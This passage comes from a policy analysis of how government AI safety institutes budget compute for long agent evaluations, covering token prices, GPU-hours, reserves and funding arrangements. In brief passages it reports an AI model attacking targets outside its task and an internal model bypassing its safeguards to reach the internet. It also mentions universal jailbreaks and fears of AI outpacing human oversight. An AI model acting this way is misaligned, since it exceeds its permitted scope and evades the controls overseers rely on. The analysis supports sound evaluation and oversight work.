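The newer Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. If cached input again costs a tenth of new input, the same run costs about $63, compared with $416 without caching. The table repeats the example at these prices and the others discussed so far.

| Price per million tokens | Basis | 1,600 runs at 100 million | 1,600 runs at 1 billion | 48,000 runs at 1 billion |
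|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.63 | Claude Opus 5.5, list price with caching | $101,000 | $1.01 million | $30 million |
| $0.80 | Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones | $128,000 | $1.28 million | $38.4 million |
| $2.30 | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | $368,000 | $3.68 million | $110 million |
| $4.16 | Claude Opus 5.5, list price without caching | $666,000 | $6.66 million | $200 million |
| $125 | Breunig's price for Claude Mythos Preview | $20 million | $200 million | $6 billion |

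A scaffold that accidentally breaks caching would make the test more than six times as expensive. Before approving a large test, an institute should pay for a few pilot runs and divide the bill by the number of tokens to get the actual price per token. Ten pilot runs at $80 each cost $800, far less than the $565,000 difference between the two Claude Opus 5.5 prices for the smallest test.

### A budget for one year

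A budget can reserve billion-token runs for the longest tasks. Suppose the institute expects to test four models in a year. Each model gets ten runs of 100 million tokens on each of 30 tasks, ten runs of 1 billion tokens on each of the ten longest tasks, and 300 behaviour runs of 100 million tokens spread over many scenarios. The table uses the 80-cent price and the $130,000 employment cost assumed earlier.

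| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests, 30 tasks | 1,200 runs at $80 | $96,000 |
| Capability tests, 10 longest tasks | 400 runs at $800 | $320,000 |
| Behaviour tests | 1,200 runs at $80 | $96,000 |
| Grading and live monitoring | 20% of model use | $102,000 |
| Machines that host the tests | 135,000 hours at $1 | $135,000 |
| Two new exercises like Zero Energy | $217,000 each | $434,000 |
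| Security staff | 2 people | $260,000 |
| Other staff | 8 people | $1,040,000 |
| Reserve | explained below | $1,000,000 |
| Total | | $3.48 million |

The grading figure comes from the token mixture above. A 100-million-token run contains about 2 million tokens of new text, which a reviewing model can read once for $8, or 10% of the run's cost. A live monitor that also reads each part once adds another 10%.

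The hosting figure, which is easy to overlook, depends on how long the runs take. At the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, 100 million tokens take about 21 hours and 1 billion take nearly nine days. All 2,800 runs would need about 135,000 hours on simulated networks, or eight weeks with 100 running at once. The $1 hourly price is an assumption, and a network with many machines could cost several times as much.

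Before the reserve is added, model use accounts for only about a fifth of the cost and people for about 70%, including those who build the two exercises. But at GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $2.30, the cost of model use would rise from $512,000 to $1.47 million. The total in the table is about a third of the US centre's annual budget and 4% of AISI's.

### Converting work into GPU-hours

For an open-weight model on the institute's own machines, the calculation starts with the number of arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about 6, because the computer also has to work out how each parameter should change. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the rule counts only these active parameters. The conversion is

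GPU-hours = k × active parameters × tokens / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

where k is 2 for running a model and 6 for training it, and utilisation is the share of the processor's peak speed that the work achieves.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and runs on processors with a peak of 10^15 operations per second. In a 100-million-token run, it has to process only the 2 million tokens that aren't cached. At 2 operations per active parameter per token, that takes 2 × 40 billion × 2 million, or 1.6 × 10^17, operations. Without caching, the run would take 50 times as many.

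Utilisation is the hardest term to estimate. Training can reach 30% or 40%, because the processor works on many tokens at once. Generating text is usually much less efficient, because the model writes one token at a time and the processor spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. Serving many runs together raises utilisation, but a small institute may not have enough runs to use the processor's full capacity.

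| Work | Assumed utilisation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run | 10% | 0.44 |
| One 100-million-token run | 1% | 4.4 |
| 1,600 such runs | 10% | 710 |
| 1,600 such runs | 1% | 7,100 |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 30% | 220 |

Even 1% utilisation may be optimistic. In the earlier example, 16 processors handled 20 runs of 15.4 hours. That is 12.3 GPU-hours per run, which implies utilisation of about 0.3% for this model. Agents often wait for a program to finish, and the processors may be idle during that time. The rule of thumb also leaves out the computation needed to read the stored record for each new token, which can be substantial when the record is long. An institute should therefore time a day of real runs before it applies for GPU-hours.

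GPU-hours don't show how many processors a project needs at once. Fine-tuning every weight of this model takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 terabytes, which would fill about 170 processors with 96 gigabytes each. Those processors could do the 220 GPU-hours of work in about 80 minutes. An institute with only 16 processors couldn't fine-tune the model this way, however long it waited. It could instead use a method that trains a small set of added parameters and needs far less memory.

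### How fast the need for tokens could grow

A time horizon that doubles every four months grows 8-fold in a year. If an institute wants its longest tasks to keep pace, the number of tokens it needs for each one depends on whether the exponent in AISI's power law applies to task length or to tokens. Under the reading that best fits AISI's examples, a task 8 times as long needs 8 to 20 times as many tokens, compared with 4 to 8 times as many under the other reading.

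Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found that current frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. At the $125 to $188 an hour used earlier for a human expert, a 16-hour task would cost $60 to $90 in model use. If the share stayed the same, a 128-hour task a year later would cost $480 to $720, about 8 times as much. The estimate applies to tasks at the horizon, where a model succeeds half the time, so a test that also includes harder tasks would probably cost more.

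There is also reason to expect longer tasks to keep needing more tokens. Epoch AI explains in a post that harder tasks often require more steps, and that further training doesn't seem to let models fit many more steps into the computation for each token.

Time may limit the growth of the longest tests before money does. If a run of 1 billion tokens takes nearly nine days, one of 8 billion takes 70 days and one of 20 billion takes 176. By then the developer may well have released a better model. Unless models become much faster or several agents can divide a task, an institute won't be able to expand its longest tests 20-fold in a year, even if it can pay for them.

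### Which price trend to use

Falling prices will offset some of this growth, but published estimates, which measure different things, range from almost no fall to a 900-fold fall in a year.

An older Epoch AI analysis gives the highest figure. It found that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The fastest falls were recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. Prices per token also don't account for the extra tokens that newer models use.

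*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a newer Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks and found that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The decline was 66% a quarter when a score had just been reached and 32% two years later. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score for 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

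The calculation is useful for budgeting because it includes both the number of tokens a model uses and their price. But the benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, not tasks that take an agent days. The saving also requires continually switching to the cheapest adequate model, and an institute that has to test GPT-6.2 Astra can't substitute a cheaper model with the same score.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines historical token prices with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold. The two trends are compatible. If the price of a given amount of computation falls 10-fold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much computation, the best result costs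 ten times as much as before.

For an institute that tests new models, the rising trend is more relevant. It is also less certain, because only a handful of models set records on each benchmark. The evidence that prices are falling for software tasks is also weak. Gundlach and colleagues' main analysis had 13 price observations for SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the three benchmarks that involves an agent. Their 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold annual fall in price to an annual rise of almost 50%. They did not cover the newer, longer agent benchmarks, which they describe as becoming prohibitively expensive.

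*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) studies list prices per token with the methods that statistical agencies use for computers. Adjusted for the models' capability, the price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), but it did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu withdrew an earlier result on the price per completed task because it was unclear from the data whether that price had risen or fallen.

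The adjusted price fell by 40% because new models were more capable than old ones at a similar price. Half of that fall came in two months, when cheap models such as GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1 entered the data. An individual model's price fell by only about 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. An institute that always tests the newest flagship model gets more capability for its money each year, but it shouldn't expect to pay much less per token.

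Zhu's index assumes three input tokens for every output token, although an agent may have a hundred, and it leaves out discounts for cached input. It also ends before the price cuts of September 2026. According to Park in the news site Forkast, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 that month with a 75% lower price for cached input, one of three cuts by leading developers within 72 hours. If Claude Opus 5.5's assumed price for cached input fell by the same proportion, the 100-million-token run would cost $34 instead of $63, while the price of a chat would hardly change.

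The next table applies the 40% and 13-fold falls to the ten longest tasks in the one-year budget, which cost $320,000 in model use.

| Change in price over the year | Tokens grow 8-fold | Tokens grow 20-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.56 million | $6.4 million |
| 40% fall | $1.54 million | $3.84 million |
| 13-fold fall | $197,000 | $492,000 |

The bottom row combines a 13-fold fall for work that AI could already do with growth in tokens from work that only the newest models can do, so it isn't a sound basis for keeping next year's budget much the same. An institute should use the first two rows for tests at the frontier. It can use the faster decline to estimate what last year's attack will cost a criminal next year, assuming he switches to the cheapest model that can carry it out.

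### Annual money and irregular releases

Governments usually allocate money by the year, and a department can carry only a limited amount of unspent money into the next one. Developers release models when they are ready, so an institute that spreads its tokens evenly over the year may run short in a month with three releases and underspend in a quiet one. Its own plans can also slip, as when AISI paused for nine weeks, about a sixth of a year, after the July 2026 incident.

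Budgets also separate capital spending, on things that last, from running costs. Processors normally count as capital and tokens as running costs, although research spending can be an exception, as in AISI's department. If a finance ministry offers an institute capital money at the end of the year, the institute may be able to buy processors but not tokens. It could then own hardware that can't run the models it most needs to test, and still need money from its running budget for electricity and staff.

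An institute's compute needs can outgrow its request before it signs a contract. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six months, and the tokens needed for the longest tasks grow about 2.8- to 4.4-fold. An institute that calculates its needs in January and signs a contract in July may therefore have asked for a quarter to a third of what it needs by then. A standing contract with each major developer, with no minimum purchase and a price that follows the public list, would avoid most of the delay.

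Processors are harder to buy at short notice. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* reports that rents for Nvidia's latest chips rose by nearly half over two months in 2026, and that the provider CoreWeave lengthened its minimum contracts from one year to three. One start-up signed a contract and had to wait another three months because a larger customer had offered three times the price.

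Reserving capacity protects an institute from such surprises, but the institute then pays for idle hours. If a reserved processor costs 60% as much per hour as one rented on demand, reserving it saves money only if the institute uses it more than 60% of the time. Many organisations seem to fall far short of that level of use. The TechRadar article cites an analysis of about 23,000 cloud clusters that found average GPU utilisation of 5%. An employee of io.net, which sells access to other people's spare processors, wrote the article, so the figure suits his argument.

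### A base, a reserve and review triggers

A sensible budget has a fixed base for work the institute can plan, such as routine monitoring, staff and a few secure machines, and a surge reserve for releases and results it can't predict. The institute can use the expected number of releases to size the reserve. If models arrive independently at an average of four a year, there is about a 95% chance of seven or fewer in a given year, so the reserve should cover three more models than expected.

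In the one-year budget, model use, grading, monitoring and hosting come to about $187,000 per model. Three extra models would cost $561,000, leaving $439,000 of the $1 million reserve for longer or more expensive runs. Alternatively, the reserve would just cover the extra $960,000 in model use if the four planned models all cost $2.30 per million tokens, but it would not cover seven models at that price. Years with extra models are probably more common than this calculation implies, because developers respond to one another's releases, as they do to one another's prices. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their prices within six weeks.

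A reserve is hard to justify if the institute rushes to spend it in the last month of the year. Extra behaviour runs are a good use for any money left in it, because the scenarios already exist and each run improves the estimate. At $80 a run, $439,000 would buy almost 5,500 runs. Buying credits for the following year is riskier, since they may expire and government accounting rules often discourage paying in advance.

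The institute also needs rules for when to change the plan. These four would cover most of the problems described here:

- If the average price per million tokens is more than 50% above the plan for two weeks, staff check the caching and recalculate the budget.
- If a model's capability curve is still rising at the token limit on important tasks, managers decide whether to pay for longer runs from the reserve.
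- If a new model solves nearly all the longest tasks, the institute stops buying repeats and spends the money on harder tasks.
- If the reserve falls below the cost of testing one model, the institute asks its department for more before the next release.

Reviews alone won't stop a fault that runs over a weekend, so each run and each project should also have an automatic spending limit. SecurityWeek reports that an unnamed company ran up a $500 million bill for Claude in a month because it set no usage limits for its employees. A public institute is unlikely to spend that much, but 100 agents stuck in a loop without caching could waste a large part of a small budget. At $416 per 100 million tokens and GPT-6.2 Astra's pace, they would cost about $47,000 a day.

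### An estimate for a larger US centre

The most detailed public proposal for a better-funded institute is the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, written by a fellow in one of its programmes using figures from mid-2025. It proposes an enlarged version of the US centre with 80 to 150 technical staff, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. AISI's budget of about $88 million falls within the annual range.

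The memo suggests that a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced GPUs would be enough for evaluation. Running all year, it would provide 1.1 million to 4.5 million GPU-hours. At the £2 (about $2.66) per GPU-hour assumed earlier, renting ordinary capacity on that scale would cost $3 million to $12 million a year, a small part of the proposed operating budget. Even at $40,000 per GPU, including its share of the other equipment, buying 512 would cost about $20 million, no more than 13% of the set-up cost.

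Much of the rest would probably pay for security. Some tests require a developer's weights and others involve secrets such as nuclear weapons designs, so the memo proposes an isolated facility that could withstand attacks by hostile states. According to the memo, a centre that can't protect the weights can't host the models without an unacceptable risk of theft. A centre that only paid to use models through developers' interfaces would cost far less to set up, but it couldn't do these tests.

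The GPU estimate looks generous for long tests of open-weight models. At 1% utilisation, the smaller cluster could complete the 1,600-run example about 150 times a year. Long tests of closed models through an interface would need a separate allowance for tokens. The $38.4 million version of the example would take 57% of the lower annual budget and 25% of the higher one. Even this enlarged centre would therefore have to choose which tasks to give a billion tokens and which behaviour to test with 300 runs.

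The memo's spending plan fits the problems of public finance fairly well. It recommends building core evaluation capacity first, using the Department of Energy's laboratories for less sensitive work and extra capacity, and exploring a national reserve of computing power for emergencies. It also calls for a multi-year appropriation and a five-year authorisation, with an independent review after three years. The appropriation is more important, because an authorisation permits Congress to fund the centre but provides no money. Three years is a reasonable interval for judging whether the centre is worth having, but it is far too long for reviewing the compute budget, since a horizon that doubles every four months would grow 512-fold in that time.

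## Should governments pay for long tests themselves?

A government could leave long tests to the companies that build the models, or make those companies pay somebody else to run them. The argument for using public money instead has four premises:

1. Governments need evidence about the most capable AI systems.
2. Developers' own tests don't provide enough of it.
3. Lack of compute is the main thing that stops public institutes from producing the rest.
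4. The results change what governments or developers do.

If only the third premise is false, a government may still have good reason to fund an institute, but it should spend the money on something other than compute.

### Evidence about the most capable systems

On 30 November 2026 the UK government published a letter from AISI's two directors to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026)). The directors wrote that developers' increasing use of AI to build their next models had brought recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, "a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster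 than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The business news site Inc. Russia summarises the figures behind the warning. In August 2026 Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen AI develop a new model entirely on its own.

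The directors' concern applies even without full automation. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems miss could affect later models. Companies also use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some, so governments may learn what AI can do long after the developers do.

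This supports long tests in particular, because a test that stops an agent after work that would take a person an hour is a poor guide to what the agent will do when a researcher leaves it with work that would take a person several days.

Uncertainty about the forecast is a reason to measure capabilities when measuring is fairly cheap, and the one-year budget worked out earlier came to about $3.5 million. A sceptic could still object that the forecast is too speculative to justify public spending. The directors admit that they don't know when progress will speed up or by how much, and many of their figures are developers' estimates of their own work. Shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, as could models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. But waiting for certainty would be risky. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day,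 warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, and a hard new exercise can take months to build.

Internal use raises a harder problem, because an institute that tests only released models can miss more capable ones already in use at the developer. Suppose a developer uses a model for three months before releasing it, and its best internal models improve at the recent rates for cyber tasks, with horizons doubling every 40 to 91 days. By the release date, the developer's newest model would have a horizon two to five times as long as that of the model being released. Released models still need testing, since criminals can use them. But evidence about the most capable systems requires access before release, which public money can't guarantee.

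### What developers' own tests leave out

Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as Prime Minister, said that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The developers' statements support him. When Anthropic postponed training a new model, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI has asked for common standards so that companies that test for longer don't lose out to faster rivals. Both companies acknowledge that careful testing has a commercial cost, and long tests take the most time.

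AISI's results are a second reason for governments to pay for long tests themselves. By December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and it attributed differences in safeguard strength mainly to each company's effort, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A company that spends little on safeguards may well spend little on testing them. An outside institute can also compare several companies' models under the same conditions.

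When AISI was founded, critics argued that it might duplicate companies' work, according to Eastern Eye. The companies have far more compute. At public prices, the agents OpenAI's researchers used in September 2026 would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares. The one-year budget described earlier includes $512,000 for model use and $1.3 million for ten staff, so models cost about 40% as much as staff. OpenAI's ratio is five times as high, and it surely pays its researchers more. If AISI matched OpenAI's ratio for 100 technical staff at the salaries assumed earlier, it would spend $26 million a year on tokens, about 30% of its budget.

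An institute can find something a developer missed without running as many tests. AISI wrote a different scenario from OpenAI's and found GPT-6 Astra attacking targets outside its task, which OpenAI's own test had missed. Nine runs would usually have been enough to reveal this behavior.

The objection that developers have earlier access is harder to answer. During the months when a company uses a model internally, nobody outside can test it unless the company or the law allows it. The second premise is therefore well supported where independence and comparison matter, but an outside institute is unlikely to be as quick as the developer.

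### Is compute what limits public testing?

Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic offered the model, which has relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given access to American organisations similar to AISI.

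Anthropic declined to comment on the report. A week earlier, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the company had said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked the company to withhold the model, but nobody confirmed this.

The UK's Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. It also called AISI the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. This is evidence against the third premise, because the institute with the most money still couldn't get the model.

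Later that month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration reportedly wanted to make sure the models were secure before partners received them. The British government said AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

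The request makes the officials' earlier suspicion more plausible but doesn't prove it. The request may also mean a delay in access rather than a permanent loss. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy without the model's usual safeguards, which probably required OpenAI's cooperation.

Supporters of more compute can reply that access is worth much less to an institute that can't afford to use it. Tests with a small token budget can miss what a model is able to do, so an institute with early access but little money could wrongly reassure a government. A developer may also be more willing to cooperate with an institute that can find problems the developer would have missed.

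Even with access, staff may be scarcer than tokens. In the one-year budget, about 70% of the cost before the reserve goes to the ten staff and the people who build the two new exercises, and about a fifth goes to model use. Doubling the money for model use would raise the total by only 15%, but the same ten staff would have to design the extra tests and check twice as many transcripts.

Good tasks are also scarce. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, lists inadequate benchmarks among three major challenges for testing capabilities and calls for harder ones that models won't soon master. METR, for example, has a shortage of very long tasks that more compute wouldn't fix.

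Some questions may be unanswerable however much a government spends on tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that risks from people misusing AI may be easier to evaluate than risks from systems that act on the wrong goals, and that evaluating the second kind may prove intractable.

The third premise is probably false as a general claim. Compute limits some tests, especially billion-token runs and precise measurements of rare behaviour. It also limits the US centre more than AISI, which has a much larger budget. In September 2026, access limited AISI more than compute did. A request for more compute is more convincing if it names tests for which an institute has the models, staff and tasks but not the compute.

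### Do the results change decisions?

A test is worth its cost if

p × G > cost

where p is the chance that the result changes a decision and G is the average benefit when it does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $40,000 test has a 1% chance of prompting a decision that prevents $10 million of damage. The test is then worth $100,000. If nobody would act differently whatever the result, the test is worth nothing for decisions, however precise it is.

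Ministers say AISI's work leads to changes. In DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testing with developers meant finding weaknesses and fixing them before wide use. The department also reported that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. That fits the minister's claim, but the companies had their own reasons to improve their safeguards and might have done so anyway. In their documentation, OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding vulnerabilities. This is better evidence, because it shows that specific findings reached the developers.

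The clearest case of a finding changing a release comes from the United States. In June 2026 the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after the authorities discovered a jailbreak. Anthropic then took its most advanced models off the global market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika. The technology industry called the government's approach unsystematic, and the European Commission warned against discriminating between partners. The case shows that a security finding can change a release quickly, but it is weaker evidence for paying for long tests, because researchers can often find a jailbreak without giving an agent a long task.

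AISI's November letter seems to have influenced the British government. Burnham quoted it to the parliamentary committee and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But he had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and much of the letter's evidence came from developers, so AISI's own long tests can account for only part of the government's response.

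Developers themselves decided on the best-documented delays. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. Anthropic moved the training of its next model from November to January, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Neither company attributed its decision to an institute's test.

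That may understate the institutes' influence, because a developer can fix a weakness without announcing who found it, and a government can warn a hospital or a bank privately. Still, the fourth premise is much better supported for safeguard testing than for long capability tests. An institute could strengthen the evidence by recording, before each expensive test, which decision the result could affect and what result would change that decision. Auditors could then check whether anyone acted on the findings.

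### Other ways to pay for tests and run them

A government that accepts the first two premises can still choose who pays for the tests and who runs them.

| Arrangement | Independence | Cost to taxpayers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded institute | Strong towards developers, weaker towards ministers | Full cost | Limited by access |
| Levy on developers | Strong if the law fixes the payment | Low | Slow to set up |
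| Developer's tests with an outside auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Low | Fast |
| Evaluators inside companies | Depends on who employs them and controls publication | Mainly salaries | Potentially fastest |
| Shared international facility | Strong towards any one company | Divided between countries | Slow to set up |

The case for a levy is that companies that create a risk, and profit from doing so, should pay to measure it. If five developers split AISI's annual budget of about $88 million equally, each would pay about $17.6 million. Anthropic's share would be about 0.002% of its value, which Minval Politika put at close to $1 trillion in September.

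Small companies would find an equal payment much harder to afford. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, made a similar objection to Amodei's plans for regulation. He called them "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb fixed costs that start-ups can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). A levy based on revenue would largely avoid this problem. But exempting a small company from the levy shouldn't exempt its models from testing, since safety advocates argue that small models that anyone can download and alter may also be dangerous. A levy also wouldn't give an institute access to withheld models unless the same law required it.

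Outside auditors could check a developer's tests without repeating most of them. If 5% of a company's recorded results are wrong, an auditor who examines 59 chosen at random has a 95% chance of including at least one error. A model could read 59 transcripts as long as those from Zero Energy for about $350 (less than $6 each), while repeating the runs would cost about $9,900. Both figures exclude staff time. The auditor can start as soon as the developer has results, but sees only the tests the developer chose to run and may be reluctant to criticise a company that can hire a different auditor.

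In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked US Senate leaders to make audits mandatory and independent, and to have the government set the standards, because companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes (ARI, 2026). Two weeks later, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. By 30 November the United States had passed no new law on the subject.

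Federally funded research centres could do some of this work. A proposal in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* suggests using centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and part of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. They also have experience in AI and cybersecurity. Taxpayers would still pay, but the government wouldn't have to staff an entire new organisation.

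Placing evaluators inside companies most directly addresses internal use. On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress consider requiring this, along with risk assessments and independent audits, and giving the government power to block training or releases. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has also called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. In *AI #197*, thezvi notes that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluator.

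At the salary assumed earlier, placing two evaluators at each of five developers would cost $1.3 million a year, or 13% of the US centre's budget. The evaluators could use the developers' compute and examine models that might never go on sale. But they would depend on the developer for information and perhaps for permission to publish, as METR did when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. They would be much more independent if a public body employed them and the law let them report to it directly. The US government might not accept British evaluators inside American companies, given its request about AISI.

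Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. A billion-token run takes nearly nine days, so evaluators could complete six runs one after another in 60 days, or many more in parallel. Anthropic's own experimental waiting period is 14 days, enough for one run and a few days to study the result.

A shared international facility would spread the cost and give smaller countries evidence they couldn't afford to produce alone. If it cost as much to set up as the enlarged US centre described earlier ($155 million to $275 million), ten countries splitting the cost equally would each pay $15.5 million to $27.5 million. No single company or government would control the results. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and using it would be a cheaper first step than constructing a new building.

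Developers would have good reason to hesitate to send model weights to such a facility. According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's security is at or just below the third of five levels in a widely accepted standard. If the companies are vulnerable to state-backed hackers, keeping another copy of the weights at a site shared by several governments would add to the risk. The United States could also refuse to take part, given that Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

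An international agreement would take time too. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, but the leaders' summit isn't until that November. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will be about eight times longer by then. Common test standards could come sooner, because countries can adopt them without sharing a building or model weights, and AISI plans to publish proposals before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.
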